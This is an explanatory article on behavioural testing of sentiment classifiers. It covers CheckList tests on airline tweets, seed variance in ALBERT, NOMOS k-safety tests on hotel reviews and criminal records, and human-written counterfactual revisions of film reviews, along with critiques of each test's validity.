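| Google | 34.6% | 12.4% | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Amazon | 5.0% | 1.4% | 24.8% | 2.8% |
| BERT | 0.0% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa | 13.2% | 10.2% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose these tests from a larger set because they produced high failure rates, so the table makes the classifiers look worse than a random selection of tests would.

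Invalid edits can't explain Google's 34.6 percent failure rate. Adding an insult would have to actually make about 150 of the 500 tweets more positive to bring that rate down to Amazon's 5 percent. The smaller rates are harder to judge. The four tweets that Microsoft's service failed on could all be invalid edits of the kind described above, so they don't show that BERT was better at this task.

### Insults and compliments in the same system

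Microsoft's service failed about 16 times as often on compliments as on insults, while Google's failed nearly three times as often on insults as on compliments. If the tests measured one general ability to tell praise from abuse, each service's two failure rates should be closer together.

Part of the difference could come from the tweets' original scores. A tweet that scores above 0.9 can't fail the insult test, because its score can't rise by more than 0.1, and a tweet that scores below 0.1 can't fail the compliment test for the same reason in reverse. If a service gives most airline tweets low scores, which seems likely given what people write to airlines, more tweets can fail the insult test than the compliment test. This could help explain the results for Google and Amazon, but not for Microsoft, which failed the compliment test more often on the same tweets, unless Microsoft's service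 scored them much higher than the others did.

A service may also react to any added sentence, whatever the sentence means. Suppose an extra sentence raises the score by 0.15, and its content then moves the score by 0.03 in the right direction. An insult would raise the score by 0.12, which is a failure, and a compliment would raise it by 0.18, which is a pass. If extra sentences lower the score instead, the service will pass on insults and fail on compliments, as Microsoft's mostly did. But a constant shift in one direction can't fully explain the results for Google's service and RoBERTa, because it can't produce many failures in both tests, and each of them failed at least one time in ten on both.

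Adding a neutral sentence, such as "We flew on Tuesday", would show whether there is such a push. The closest test in the table adds a link or handle. Amazon's service was the most sensitive to these additions but did fairly well on insults, so sensitivity to extra text doesn't by itself cause directional failures. However, the link test counts changes in both directions, so it can't show whether the additions push predictions up or down.

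Google's service also got 15 percent of the short, obvious sentences wrong, including positive ones like "I like this seat". A service that gets such plain words wrong on their own will sometimes get them wrong at the end of a tweet. This can't explain RoBERTa's failures, because it got nearly all of those sentences right and still failed on 13.2 percent of tweets with an added insult. Those failures more likely come from how the insult combines with the rest of the tweet.

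Some of Microsoft's failures on compliments might be excusable because of sarcasm, but it is hard to say how many without the individual tweets. At least one of the classifiers failed on a published example that isn't sarcastic, "Great trip on 2672 yesterday... You are extraordinary."

### Why accuracy didn't predict it

BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. BERT got 92.7 percent of the test sentences right and RoBERTa got 94.8 percent. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick RoBERTa, even though it failed on 66 of the 500 tweets with an added insult and BERT failed on none.

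Accuracy and the directional rule measure different things. Accuracy counts correct labels, so it doesn't change when a score rises from 0.05 to 0.20 if the label stays negative. It is also an average over the kinds of sentence in the benchmark. If 1 percent of the sentences ended in an abrupt insult and a model got all of those wrong, its accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. Film reviews differ from tweets, so a model that does well on one may behave strangely on the other.

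Extreme scores may have helped BERT achieve its perfect record on insults. Its training data had only "positive" and "negative" labels, and it failed on 94.6 percent of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". Since scores between 1/3 and 2/3 counted as neutral, BERT must usually have scored these sentences nearer the ends of the scale. The logistic curve is flat there, so a small push in the wrong direction is less likely to show up in the score. But extreme scores don't guarantee a pass, since RoBERTa failed on 81.8 percent of neutral sentences and still broke the directional rule often.

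RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT, and it also did better on every negation test containing an emotional word, often by a wide margin.

### Negation

Ribeiro and colleagues tested negation with short sentences made from templates.

| Example | Expected | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
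| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

A failure rate of 100 percent on one of these tests looks worse than it is, because all the test's sentences share a construction and a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get them all wrong. BERT was right 91.5 percent of the time and RoBERTa 93.9 percent on ordinary film-review sentences containing some form of negation, which made up 18 percent of the SST-2 validation set.

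The negation tests show that few of these classifiers could revise their interpretation of an earlier phrase in light of a later one. RoBERTa usually could, as when "but it wasn't" reversed the effect of "awful" on its prediction. This ability might also explain why adding an insult sometimes raised RoBERTa's score, if it let the insult interact wrongly with the rest of the tweet. BERT was worse at revising but never failed the insult test. With only two models, the pattern may be a coincidence.

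### Five hours with Microsoft's own team

Microsoft's service had been tested far more than a typical research model. Its developers used public benchmarks and their own collections of difficult cases, including negation and emojis, and had fixed many bugs that they or their customers found. Ribeiro, who worked at Microsoft Research, and his colleagues invited these developers to a roughly five-hour session to see whether CheckList would find anything new.

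Ribeiro and colleagues explained the method to the developers but didn't share the tests they had already written. The developers came up with about 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests and the rest split about equally between invariance and directional tests. They had time to program about 20. Some tested things that Ribeiro and colleagues hadn't thought of, such as feelings expressed in hashtags ("#IHateYou"), wishes that imply a complaint ("I wish it was good"), and the absence of something a customer would expect, such as air conditioning in a room. The developers also wanted to compare single sentences with whole paragraphs, where the averaging problem would be most likely to appear.

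The developers found many bugs they hadn't known about during the session. They planned to fix them in the next version and said they would make CheckList part of their routine. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report bug counts or failure rates from the session, so it is evidence that experienced developers found the method useful but doesn't measure how bad the service was. The planned fixes are another reason to treat the 2019 figures as out of date.

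### The same model trained ten times

The published failure rates for BERT and RoBERTa each come from one trained copy. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, so a second copy trained on the same data will differ slightly. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) examined how much this matters. They trained ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT, ten times on SST-2, changing only the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Nine copies reached between 94 and 95 percent accuracy. The other reached only 90.8 percent, and the main analysis excludes it.

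Khurana and colleagues adapted 18 CheckList tests to film reviews. Two of the tests added phrases to 500 reviews, producing 5,500 texts for the praise test and 5,000 for the complaint test, including the originals. The stated expectation is the strong rule, which is stricter than the one for the airline tweets. An added complaint should increase the model's confidence in "negative", and added praise should increase its confidence in "positive". But when they compare the copies, they count a text as a failure if the confidence moved against the expected direction, which is closer to the weak rule. The low failure rates on added praise also suggest some leniency, since the model's confidence in "positive" has almost no room to rise on many glowing reviews.

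Added praise caused only one of the nine copies of ALBERT to fail on any reviews, and that copy failed on very few. Added complaints caused failures more often than added praise, as they did for RoBERTa and for Google's and Amazon's services.

For most of the 18 tests, the failure rate differed little from copy to copy. The widest spread was on negated praise with neutral words in the middle, like the sentence about the pilot and the Tuesday. But two copies with the same failure rate can fail on different texts. To measure this, Khurana and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic normally applied to people who label the same material:

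$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is how often two copies agree on average, and $\bar{P}_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means the copies always agree, and a value near 0 means they agree about as often as they would by chance.

| Mistakes on | Kappa, ordinary training | Kappa, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film-review sentences | 0.388 | 0.411 |
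| Feelings that suit a genre, such as a terrifying horror film | 0.582 | 0.660 |
| Negated praise with neutral words in the middle | 0.108 | 0.142 |
| Reviews with an added complaint | −0.031 | −0.062 |

The copies made many of the same mistakes on ordinary sentences. Their mistakes overlapped even more on horror films, where nearly all of them took "terrifying" as criticism. When a complaint was added, their failures overlapped no more than expected by chance.

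Every copy of ALBERT learned from the same film reviews. If misleading associations in those reviews, such as a polite word that appears mostly in praise, had caused the model to raise its scores, the copies should fail on the same tweets. Their lack of agreement suggests that random differences in training caused most of these failures. However, kappa is less reliable when failures are few, and the finding may not extend to other models. A service that fails on a third of all tweets probably has a more systematic problem.

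Retraining a model may fix every failure on a developer's list and produce about as many new ones elsewhere, so the developer has to rerun the whole test and compare the failure rates. Likewise, a second copy of RoBERTa, trained separately, might well have failed on different tweets. ALBERT's fairly steady rates make it less likely that luck alone explains the gap between RoBERTa's 13.2 percent and BERT's zero, but testing one copy of each can't rule it out.

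Khurana and colleagues hoped to make the copies more alike by using stochastic weight averaging. A model's weights keep shifting during training, so their final values depend partly on when training stops. The researchers trained ten more copies with the same seeds, in the usual way for the first two passes through the data. They then kept the learning rate constant and averaged each copy's weights from the end of every further pass. This takes much less computation than training several models and combining their predictions.

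Averaging raised accuracy for seven of the ten seeds, and failure rates on most tests fell slightly or stayed the same, but two of the copies became considerably worse at negation. Averaging also did not make the copies agree about added complaints, where kappa stayed just below zero.

The study originally covered only five seeds. With the weak copy left out, averaging seemed to make the remaining four agree much more about ordinary sentences, raising kappa from 0.227 to 0.360. After Khurana and colleagues added five more seeds, kappa rose only from 0.388 to 0.411, as shown in the table.

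## Hotel reviews with more complaints added: the NOMOS tests

The insults that Ribeiro and colleagues added to airline tweets clearly made the text more negative but were not very realistic. Testers can get thousands of realistic complaints by taking them from other customers. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) did this with hotel reviews in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. They state the directional rule as "if a review becomes more negative, then the sentiment should not become more positive". Their classifier failed about one test in six. However, it is less clear than with the tweets that the edits always made the text more negative.

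### Rules that take more than one run to check

Christakis and colleagues treat the rule as a k-safety property, a term from formal methods, the study of how to state and prove what programs do. Here $k$ is the number of runs a tester has to look at together to find a violation. The directional rule for sentiment is a 2-safety property, because the tester needs the predictions from before and after the text is made more negative. A bank's loan program could have the same kind of rule: if it refuses someone a loan, it should also refuse them after their income falls. A rule that the program should refuse anyone with no income would be a 1-safety property, since a single approval breaks it.

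Larger values of $k$ come up when chance is involved. In the computer game LunarLander, a program steers a spacecraft down to uneven ground. Lowering the ground gives the program more time, so it should land successfully at least as often. But the engines fire somewhat unpredictably, so Christakis and colleagues play ten games from each of the two starting positions and compare the number of successful landings, which makes this a 20-safety property. In a footnote to his thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, Enişer (2025) points out that a tester could also treat each set of ten games as one run. The same test would then have a $k$ of 2, so a higher $k$ doesn't mean a stricter rule.

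Christakis and colleagues designed a small language for writing down such properties and called it NOMOS, after the Greek word for law. A NOMOS specification has conditions on the inputs, code that runs the model, and conditions on the outputs. Software turns each specification into a Python program five to six times as long, which generates the tests and records the failures.

### The hotel specification, line by line

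The reviews come from Booking.com, where guests write what they liked and what they disliked in separate sections. A tester can therefore add a complaint by pasting text into the "disliked" section, without rewriting any sentences. The specification is 14 lines long.

| Lines | Main instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | `input x1`, `input x2` | Draw two reviews at random |
| 3–4 | `getFeat` | Copy the complaint section of each review, as `v1` and `v2` |
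| 5 | `strConcat(v1, v2)` | Join the two complaint sections into one, `v3` |
| 6 | `setFeat(x1, 1, v3)` | Make `x3`, a copy of `x1` with the joined complaints in place of its own |
| 7–8 | `output d1`, `output d3` | Name the two predictions |
| 9–12 | `predict(x1)`, `predict(x3)` | Run the classifier on the original and the edited review |
| 13 | (a comment) | Note that 0 means positive and 1 means negative |
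| 14 | `ensures d1 <= d3` | Require that the label does not go from negative to positive |

Suppose the guest who wrote `x1` liked "friendly staff" and disliked "tiny room", and the guest who wrote `x2` disliked "no kettle". The edited review keeps "friendly staff", but its complaint section becomes "tiny room no kettle". The classifier receives only the complaint from `x2`, not the full review.

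With labels of 0 and 1, the last line fails only when `d1` is 1 and `d3` is 0. The test has no tolerance because it compares labels, not scores. If the classifier's cutoff is 0.5, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 fails and a rise from 0.05 to 0.45 passes. Under the airline tests' tolerance of 0.1, the first would pass and the second would fail.

### What the classifier was and how often it failed

Christakis and colleagues built a classifier with two parts. An existing network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns any text into 512 numbers, so that similar sentences get similar numbers. A much smaller network, which they trained, reads those numbers and predicts whether the review is positive or negative. A review counted as positive if the guest had given the hotel more than 6 out of 10. They kept equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, about 170,000 in total, and trained on 90 percent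 of them. The classifier reached 82 percent accuracy.

They tested four properties, with 5,000 tests for each, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The table gives the average number of distinct failures, which they call unique bugs, and that number as a percentage of the 5,000 tests.

| Edit | The label should not become | Unique bugs | Share of 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the positive comments | more positive | 861.1 | 17.2% |
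| Add more positive comments | more negative | 876.1 | 17.5% |
| Delete the negative comments | more negative | 756.2 | 15.1% |
| Add more negative comments | more positive | 794.6 | 15.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 3,288 unique bugs for hotels is the sum of the four rows. Each row has 5,000 tests, so the failure rate is 3,288 out of 20,000, or 16.4 percent.

The ten seeds only changed which reviews the software drew. They all tested the same trained network, so the averages are precise for this copy but don't measure how much a second copy would differ. Khurana and colleagues could measure that because they had ten copies of ALBERT.

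Counting only distinct failures makes the rates for deletions slightly too low. Adding a comment involves two random reviews, so the same pair almost never comes up twice. Deleting one involves a single review, and the tenth of the data that was left for testing contains only about 17,000. Among 5,000 random draws from 17,000 reviews, the expected number of different ones is

$$17{,}000\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{17{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000}\right)\approx 4{,}330$$

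Dividing by 4,330 raises the rate from 17 to about 20 percent for deleted praise and from 15 to about 17 percent for deleted complaints.

A larger correction is needed because about half of the 20,000 tests could not fail. A test that adds a complaint or deletes praise can fail only if the classifier labelled the original review negative, and a test that adds praise or deletes a complaint can fail only if it labelled the original positive. All four properties draw on the same reviews, so about half the tests pass automatically whatever share of the reviews the classifier labels positive. Among the tests that could fail, about a third did, compared with half for a classifier that labelled every edited review by tossing a coin.

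Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, in *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, use these foregone conclusions to save time. Their tool skips the second run of the model whenever the first has already settled the result. This happened in about 38 percent of tests on the same hotel classifier. (The tool sometimes runs the edited review first, so the share needn't be half.)

A failure rate of a third is surprisingly high for a classifier with 82 percent accuracy. Google's service failed on a similar share of tweets with an added insult, but a rise of just over 0.1 counted as a failure in that test, while in the hotel test the label had to change. The same software found far fewer failures in a classifier of handwritten digits, which was expected to read a sharp digit correctly if it had read the blurred version correctly. Christakis and colleagues report 15.6 unique bugs in 5,000 of those tests.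 Either the hotel classifier was very unreliable or something was wrong with many of the tests.

### What a donated complaint can do to a review

The added complaint usually comes from a review of a different hotel, which is probably the least serious of the problems. The result can be absurd, as when a guest complains that the pool was closed and then that there was no pool. But a reader would still see two complaints instead of one, and would be unlikely to think better of the hotel.

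A complaint taken from another review can also be much milder than the one it is added to. Half of the reviews come from guests who gave the hotel more than 6 out of 10, and their complaints may be as small as a missing kettle. Adding such a complaint to a furious review may raise the score through averaging, as in the earlier example of the flat pillows. Some dilution is plausible because the encoder represents text of any length with 512 numbers.

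Some complaint sections contain no complaint. The collection, described on the dataset-sharing site OpenML, covers 515,000 reviews of 1,493 luxury hotels in Europe. If a guest left the complaint section empty, the data contains "No Negative" in its place, and an empty praise section contains "No Positive". Guests may also type something like "Nothing". When the software draws a review with an empty complaint section as the donor, it pastes "No Negative" after another guest's complaint, and the test requires the result to be at least as negative as before.

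Guests who found nothing to complain about presumably give high scores, so it is reasonable for a classifier to treat "No Negative" as a sign of a happy guest. If its score rises when those words appear after "tiny room", the error lies in how it handles an artificial text that no guest would write, not in how it reads complaints. Deletions have the same problem, because removing "No Negative" from a cheerful review removes evidence that the guest was happy, and the classifier's confidence may reasonably fall.

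The dataset's creator also removed the punctuation, so nothing separates the pasted texts. "No Negative" followed by "rude staff" becomes "No Negative rude staff", which could be read as denying that the staff were rude. This has a limited effect on the tests that add complaints, because a review with no complaint will mostly start out with a positive prediction, and then it can't fail the test.

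It is unclear whether Christakis and colleagues filtered out the placeholders. A filter would take one extra line in NOMOS, a `requires` condition that `v2` is not "No Negative". The printed specification has no such line, and neither version of the paper mentions a filter, although the code that loads the reviews could contain one.

If one donor in five had an empty complaint section, 1,000 of the 5,000 tests would have pasted in a placeholder. If the classifier also called half of the original reviews negative, about 500 of those tests could have failed. Even if all 500 did, about 295 of the 795 failures would remain, or 7 percent of the other 4,000 tests. Placeholders could account for all 795 only if nearly a third of the donors had them and every placeholder test that could fail did. The four failure rates are also close together, which would be a coincidence if one placeholder were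 the main cause, unless "No Positive" caused about as many failures as "No Negative".

### A complaint that depends on its heading

Separate sections create another difficulty, because the sentiment is often in the heading. A guest who writes "the breakfast" under "disliked" is complaining, but those words are neutral without the heading.

The network's size suggests that the classifier's input didn't include the "liked" and "disliked" headings. Christakis and colleagues report two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, and about 160,000 adjustable numbers. Those layers need about 164,000 if the input is a single set of 512 numbers. If the liked and disliked sections had been encoded separately, as 512 numbers each, and then joined, the network would have needed about 295,000. So the two sections were probably encoded as one piece of text, and unless somebody added the headings back, nothing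 marked whether a phrase like "the breakfast" came from the liked section or the disliked one.

Adding "the breakfast" does not make the text more negative for a classifier that reads it in this form. It may even make the text more positive, if guests mention breakfast more often when they enjoyed it. The edit is valid for a person filling in the form, but not for someone who sees only the joined text. Deleting all the praise from a review can also leave a few bare nouns that nobody could label with confidence.

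Guests don't always follow the headings either. A guest with no complaints may use the space for complaints to write that they loved everything and will be back. A filter that looks for the exact words "No Negative" would miss this.

### Could the labels be the wrong way round?

Christakis and colleagues say that only about 85,000 of the more than 515,000 reviews scored above 6, and that they labelled these positive. That would mean that five in six guests at luxury hotels gave a score of 6 or less. It seems more likely that about 85,000 reviews were negative.

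This may just be a slip in one sentence, but the last line of the specification depends on 0 meaning positive and 1 meaning negative. If the classifier had learned the opposite code, the software would have counted every correct change of label as a failure and every wrong one as a pass. That could explain the high failure rate, since a working classifier could well switch a third of its positive labels to negative when somebody adds a complaint. The evidence is only circumstantial, and the authors may have had the code right. Printing 20 of the failing pairs with their scores would show which code the classifier had learned.

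Reading the pairs would help with the other doubts too, since that is how Cho and colleagues found their false alarms. A tester could also select the added complaints more carefully. The dataset records each complaint's word count and the score each guest gave, so the software could draw only complaints of at least ten words from guests who gave low scores.

However, the scores don't always match what guests write. UNED's *Hotel Review Corpus*, a smaller collection of Booking.com reviews from a Spanish university, was labeled by hand because in many reviews the score bore no relation to the text. This mismatch also affects the 82 percent accuracy. If a guest writes mostly complaints but gives the hotel an 8, a classifier that correctly identifies the text as negative is still marked wrong.

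### Making a criminal record worse

The problems with donated complaints mostly disappear when the input is a row of numbers. Christakis and colleagues also tested models that predict whether somebody will offend again, trained on COMPAS, a dataset about people in the American criminal justice system. One property adds between 1 and 10 felonies to a person's record and requires that the predicted risk doesn't fall. Adding felonies always makes a record worse, so nobody has to read the new one to check.

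A model could still fail often when the edits were clean. A small neural network failed an average of 42.9 out of 5,000 tests, or just under 1 percent, when felonies were added. When misdemeanours, which are less serious crimes, were added, it failed an average of 619.7, or 12 percent, not far below the hotel classifier's rate. A decision tree trained on the same data never failed when misdemeanours were added. These failures can't be false alarms of the kind that pasting "No Negative" into a review can cause, though it is still open to question whether each extra misdemeanour makes a new offence more likely.

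Both models passed every test that marked a person as a repeat offender or removed the mark. This is weak evidence that they respond to the mark in the right direction, because Christakis and colleagues found that it almost never affected the predictions.

Fluri and colleagues used the same records to test OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo. They described a suspect and asked whether to grant bail, and the model answered yes, no or undecided. For each of 1,560 suspects, they made ten altered records, some better and some worse, by switching the arrest between a misdemeanour and a felony or by changing the number of earlier crimes. For 78 suspects (5 percent), the model denied bail but then changed its decision when the record got worse. In one case, it would have approved bail if the suspect had committed an additional crime.

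This 5 percent isn't directly comparable to the 16 percent for hotels, because each suspect had several chances to produce a failure. If half of the ten altered records were worse and each of the 78 suspects failed on only one of them, the rate per pair would be 1 percent. On the other hand, suspects who got bail on their original record couldn't fail at all, which lowers the rate.

The model may also have changed its answer by chance. Fluri and colleagues used the setting meant to prevent this, but OpenAI's models can still answer the same question differently. In a separate forecasting experiment, they found that chance accounted for less than a fifth of the serious inconsistencies, but they give no such figure for bail. Asking about each of the 78 suspects again, with nothing changed, would show how many of the reversals were due to chance.

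Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model was fairly consistent about bail because the records contain only a few facts, so simple rules are enough to make a decision. The same model was much less consistent at forecasting things like sports records. A hotel review is closer to the forecasting questions, since it can mention almost anything. So some of the gap between bail records and reviews is probably real, not just a result of bad edits.

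### Training on the failures

A tester might want to train the classifier on the 795 reviews it gets wrong. Christakis and colleagues call specifications a potentially endless source of training examples, but they tried the idea only on the spacecraft game.

Christakis and colleagues' method alternates between training the program that steers the spacecraft and testing it. The software saves the starting positions where the program broke the rule, and later practice games begin from those positions more and more often. They trained ten programs this way and ten in the usual way, saving many versions of each. When they compared the versions with the fewest failures from the two runs in each pair, the new method had fewer failures in eight pairs and the same number in two. When they compared the versions that played best, the new method played better in nine pairs and had fewer failures in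 seven.

Enişer reports more mixed results from a separate study with three games. In a driving game, training on failures led to fewer of them without hurting performance. In LunarLander, it helped only when he accepted versions that scored up to 3 percent lower, and it didn't help in a game about a two-legged walking robot. He found no single group of settings that worked well in all three.

Hotel reviews would be harder, because the game can judge its own results. A starting position that caused a failure is an ordinary position, and when the spacecraft crashes, the simulator records a crash. A failed sentiment test doesn't show which of the two predictions to correct. A developer could pay people to label the edited reviews, or could penalise the classifier for the pair as a whole by adding a term like

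$$\max\left(0,\; f(x') - f(x) - \tau\right)$$

to the quantity that training tries to reduce. The term is zero when the pair obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. It can't be the only goal, because the always-negative program would reduce it to zero.

Invalid edits would also do more harm in training than in testing. If "No Negative" is pasted into a test review, somebody can find and discard the resulting false alarm. Training on the same edit would push the classifier to stop treating those words as a positive sign, making it less accurate on reviews from guests who had no complaints.

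Even with clean pairs, a classifier might learn to handle pasted hotel complaints and still fail on an insult at the end of a tweet. Fluri and colleagues found limited evidence of a similar problem when they changed GPT-4's instructions to make its forecasts more consistent, as a low-effort substitute for training. They told it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Serious contradictions between its answers to a question and its opposite fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but serious disagreements between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

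## Reviews rewritten by people: how hard a minimal edit is

Pasting one guest's complaint into another guest's review often leaves the tester unsure whether the review got worse. Paying a person to rewrite the review costs more but removes most of that doubt. The tester asks for a minimal edit, which changes the sentiment of the text, keeps it coherent and alters nothing else.

These demands conflict even in a very short review, such as this invented one:

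> A slow comedy with three jokes. I checked my watch twice and left before the end. 2 out of 10.

The smallest edit that might make the review positive is changing the 2 to a 9, but then the reviewer loves a film they walked out of. Changing "slow" to "sharp" improves the first sentence but makes the second seem stranger. To make the review coherent, the editor has to remove the walkout and the mention of the watch, and probably add some jokes. These edits change what happened in the cinema as well as the reviewer's opinion, and the two can't be cleanly separated because walking out is both an event and an expression of opinion.

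Flipping a classifier's label takes much less editing. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) describes a program that often does it by changing one or two sentiment words in a film review, while the rest of the review still supports the old label. Researchers who generate edits therefore check each requirement separately. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) measures whether the sentiment about one chosen aspect flips, whether the sentiment about other aspects stays the same, and how much of the wording changes. It also counts contradictions left in the text, such as calling the same thing "poor and smooth". Doing well on one check can mean doing worse on another. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) found in *iFlip* that generated edits that flipped the label more reliably also strayed a little further from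 the original.

### Five minutes and 65 cents

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) made the best-known attempt to get such edits from people, in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They removed the longest fifth of a standard collection of IMDb film reviews, then drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, rewrote each review so that the opposite label applied. The instructions were to keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A review rewritten this way is called a counterfactual revision.

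A revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65, or $7.80 an hour. At that rate, 5,000 revisions cost $3,250 and take more than 400 hours, while adding "You are lame" to 5,000 tweets costs almost nothing.

Over four weeks, Kaushik and colleagues read every revision and rejected about 2 percent, either as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed. For 60 of the 2,500 reviews, they accepted neither revision. Two rejections for each of those 60 would make 120, already more than the 100 that 2 percent of 5,000 revisions gives, so nearly all the rejections came in pairs unless some of those 60 received only one revision. If each revision had an independent 2 percent chance of rejection, only about one of the 2,500 reviews would have had both rejected. It seems that people can reverse the sentiment of most reviews in five minutes, but that a few reviews are too hard for nearly everyone.

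The reasons given for rejecting revisions don't include changing too much, so the first two demands were checked more strictly than the third. The researchers kept one randomly chosen accepted revision for each of the remaining 2,440 reviews. They used 1,707 of the resulting pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

### Two editors rarely make the same edit

Because two people rewrote each review, Kaushik and colleagues could measure how far they agreed. They marked the positions in the original where each editor had replaced or inserted something, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of positions, $A$ and $B$:

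$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the review is "Dull plot, weak acting, nice music". One editor writes "Clever plot, strong acting, nice music", changing the first and third words. Another writes "Clever plot, weak acting, glorious music", changing the first and fifth. Between them they changed three positions, and only one of those was changed by both, so the similarity is 33 percent. Both revisions are positive and coherent, and both change two words, so neither is more minimal than the other.

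Agreement on the real reviews was 25.5 percent. If both editors changed the same number of words, about four in ten of one editor's changes fell where the other's did, since $2J/(1+J) \approx 0.41$ for $J = 0.255$. Agreement fell steadily with length, from 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks to 16.2 percent for those with more than 300. Editors agreed more about which words to replace (19.3 percent) than about where to insert new ones (14.3 percent).

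Long reviews state their opinion in many places, and an editor can leave some of them alone, so agreement between editors should fall with length if many edits are acceptable. But careless extra changes would also lower agreement, and the measure can't distinguish the two causes. It also ignores which words the editors chose, so if one replaced "dull" with "clever" and another replaced it with "idiotic", they would count as agreeing. Still, agreement this low means that a review rarely has only one minimal edit, and that a classifier's failure rate will depend partly on who edited the reviews.

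Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit.

| Kind of edit | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a fact into a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | the same adjectives in quotation marks, plus "(who are they kidding?)" |
| Inserting a modifier | "Atlantis' landscape" | "Atlantis' predictable landscape" |
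| Replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

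Several of these edits leave the original praise in place. The sarcastic version still contains "deep" and "realistic", which a classifier that adds up word weights will still count as praise. "Only slightly more intriguing" is weaker praise but not a complaint, so on its own it would suit a directional test but wouldn't change the label. A new star rating gives the verdict in a single number, so it tests almost no understanding of the prose. Plain word swaps were also common. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they removed most often included "bad" and "worst", and the words they added most often included "great" and "good".

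### How the classifiers did

Kaushik and colleagues tested several classifiers on the 488 held-out reviews and their revisions. The table shows three of them: a model with one weight per word, an LSTM (a neural network that reads text word by word) and BERT. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on the originals, then on the revisions.

| Training reviews | Word weights | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
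| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both of these | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and the revisions | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.3 percent on original reviews to 55.7 percent on their revisions, not far above guessing. After training on both kinds of review, it reached 81.7 percent on originals (81.5 in the paper's results table) and 92.0 percent on revisions. Before training on revisions, BERT scored only 5.2 points lower on them than on originals, a difference of about 25 reviews out of 488. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT relied less on the quirks of film reviews because it had already been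 trained on so much other text.

Those quirks are visible in the word-weight classifier, which had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The editors had no reason to change either word, so when they made a negative review of a horror film positive, the word "horror" still lowered its score by as much as before.

Training on pairs removes such weights, and the arithmetic is short. Take a word-weight classifier with the logistic function, trained in the usual way, and a pair of texts $x$ and $x'$, one positive and one negative. For any word that occurs once in each text, the combined push on its weight is proportional to

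$$1 - f(x) - f(x')$$

Suppose the classifier assigns a score of 0.6 to a positive review of a horror film and 0.1 to its negative revision. The expression equals 0.3, so training raises the weight of every shared word, including "horror", until the two scores average 0.5. Only the words that differ can then separate the two texts.

The LSTM trained only on revisions also did poorly on the ordinary reviews, getting 62.5 percent right, which suggests that revisions have quirks of their own. BERT could tell whether a review was an original or a revision with 77.3 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. Some of the drop in accuracy on revisions may therefore come from their odd style rather than from trouble with sentiment.

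### Experts rewrite the same reviews

Revisions by researchers who know the task well should contain less of that oddness. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, rewrote test examples from ten datasets, including the film reviews that the crowd workers had revised. A contrast set is a small group of texts close to one original, most of them with a different correct label. For the film reviews, each set had only one revision. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking revisions of 588 reviews, or roughly seven minutes on each. The researchers avoided using a model to choose the edits, because that would have biased the test towards that model's weaknesses.

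Even these revisions show how hard a minimal edit is. One original review calls a collection of short films the greatest film the reviewer saw in 2002. The revision calls it the most horrendous, but keeps the closing remark that the work testifies to real freedom of speech.

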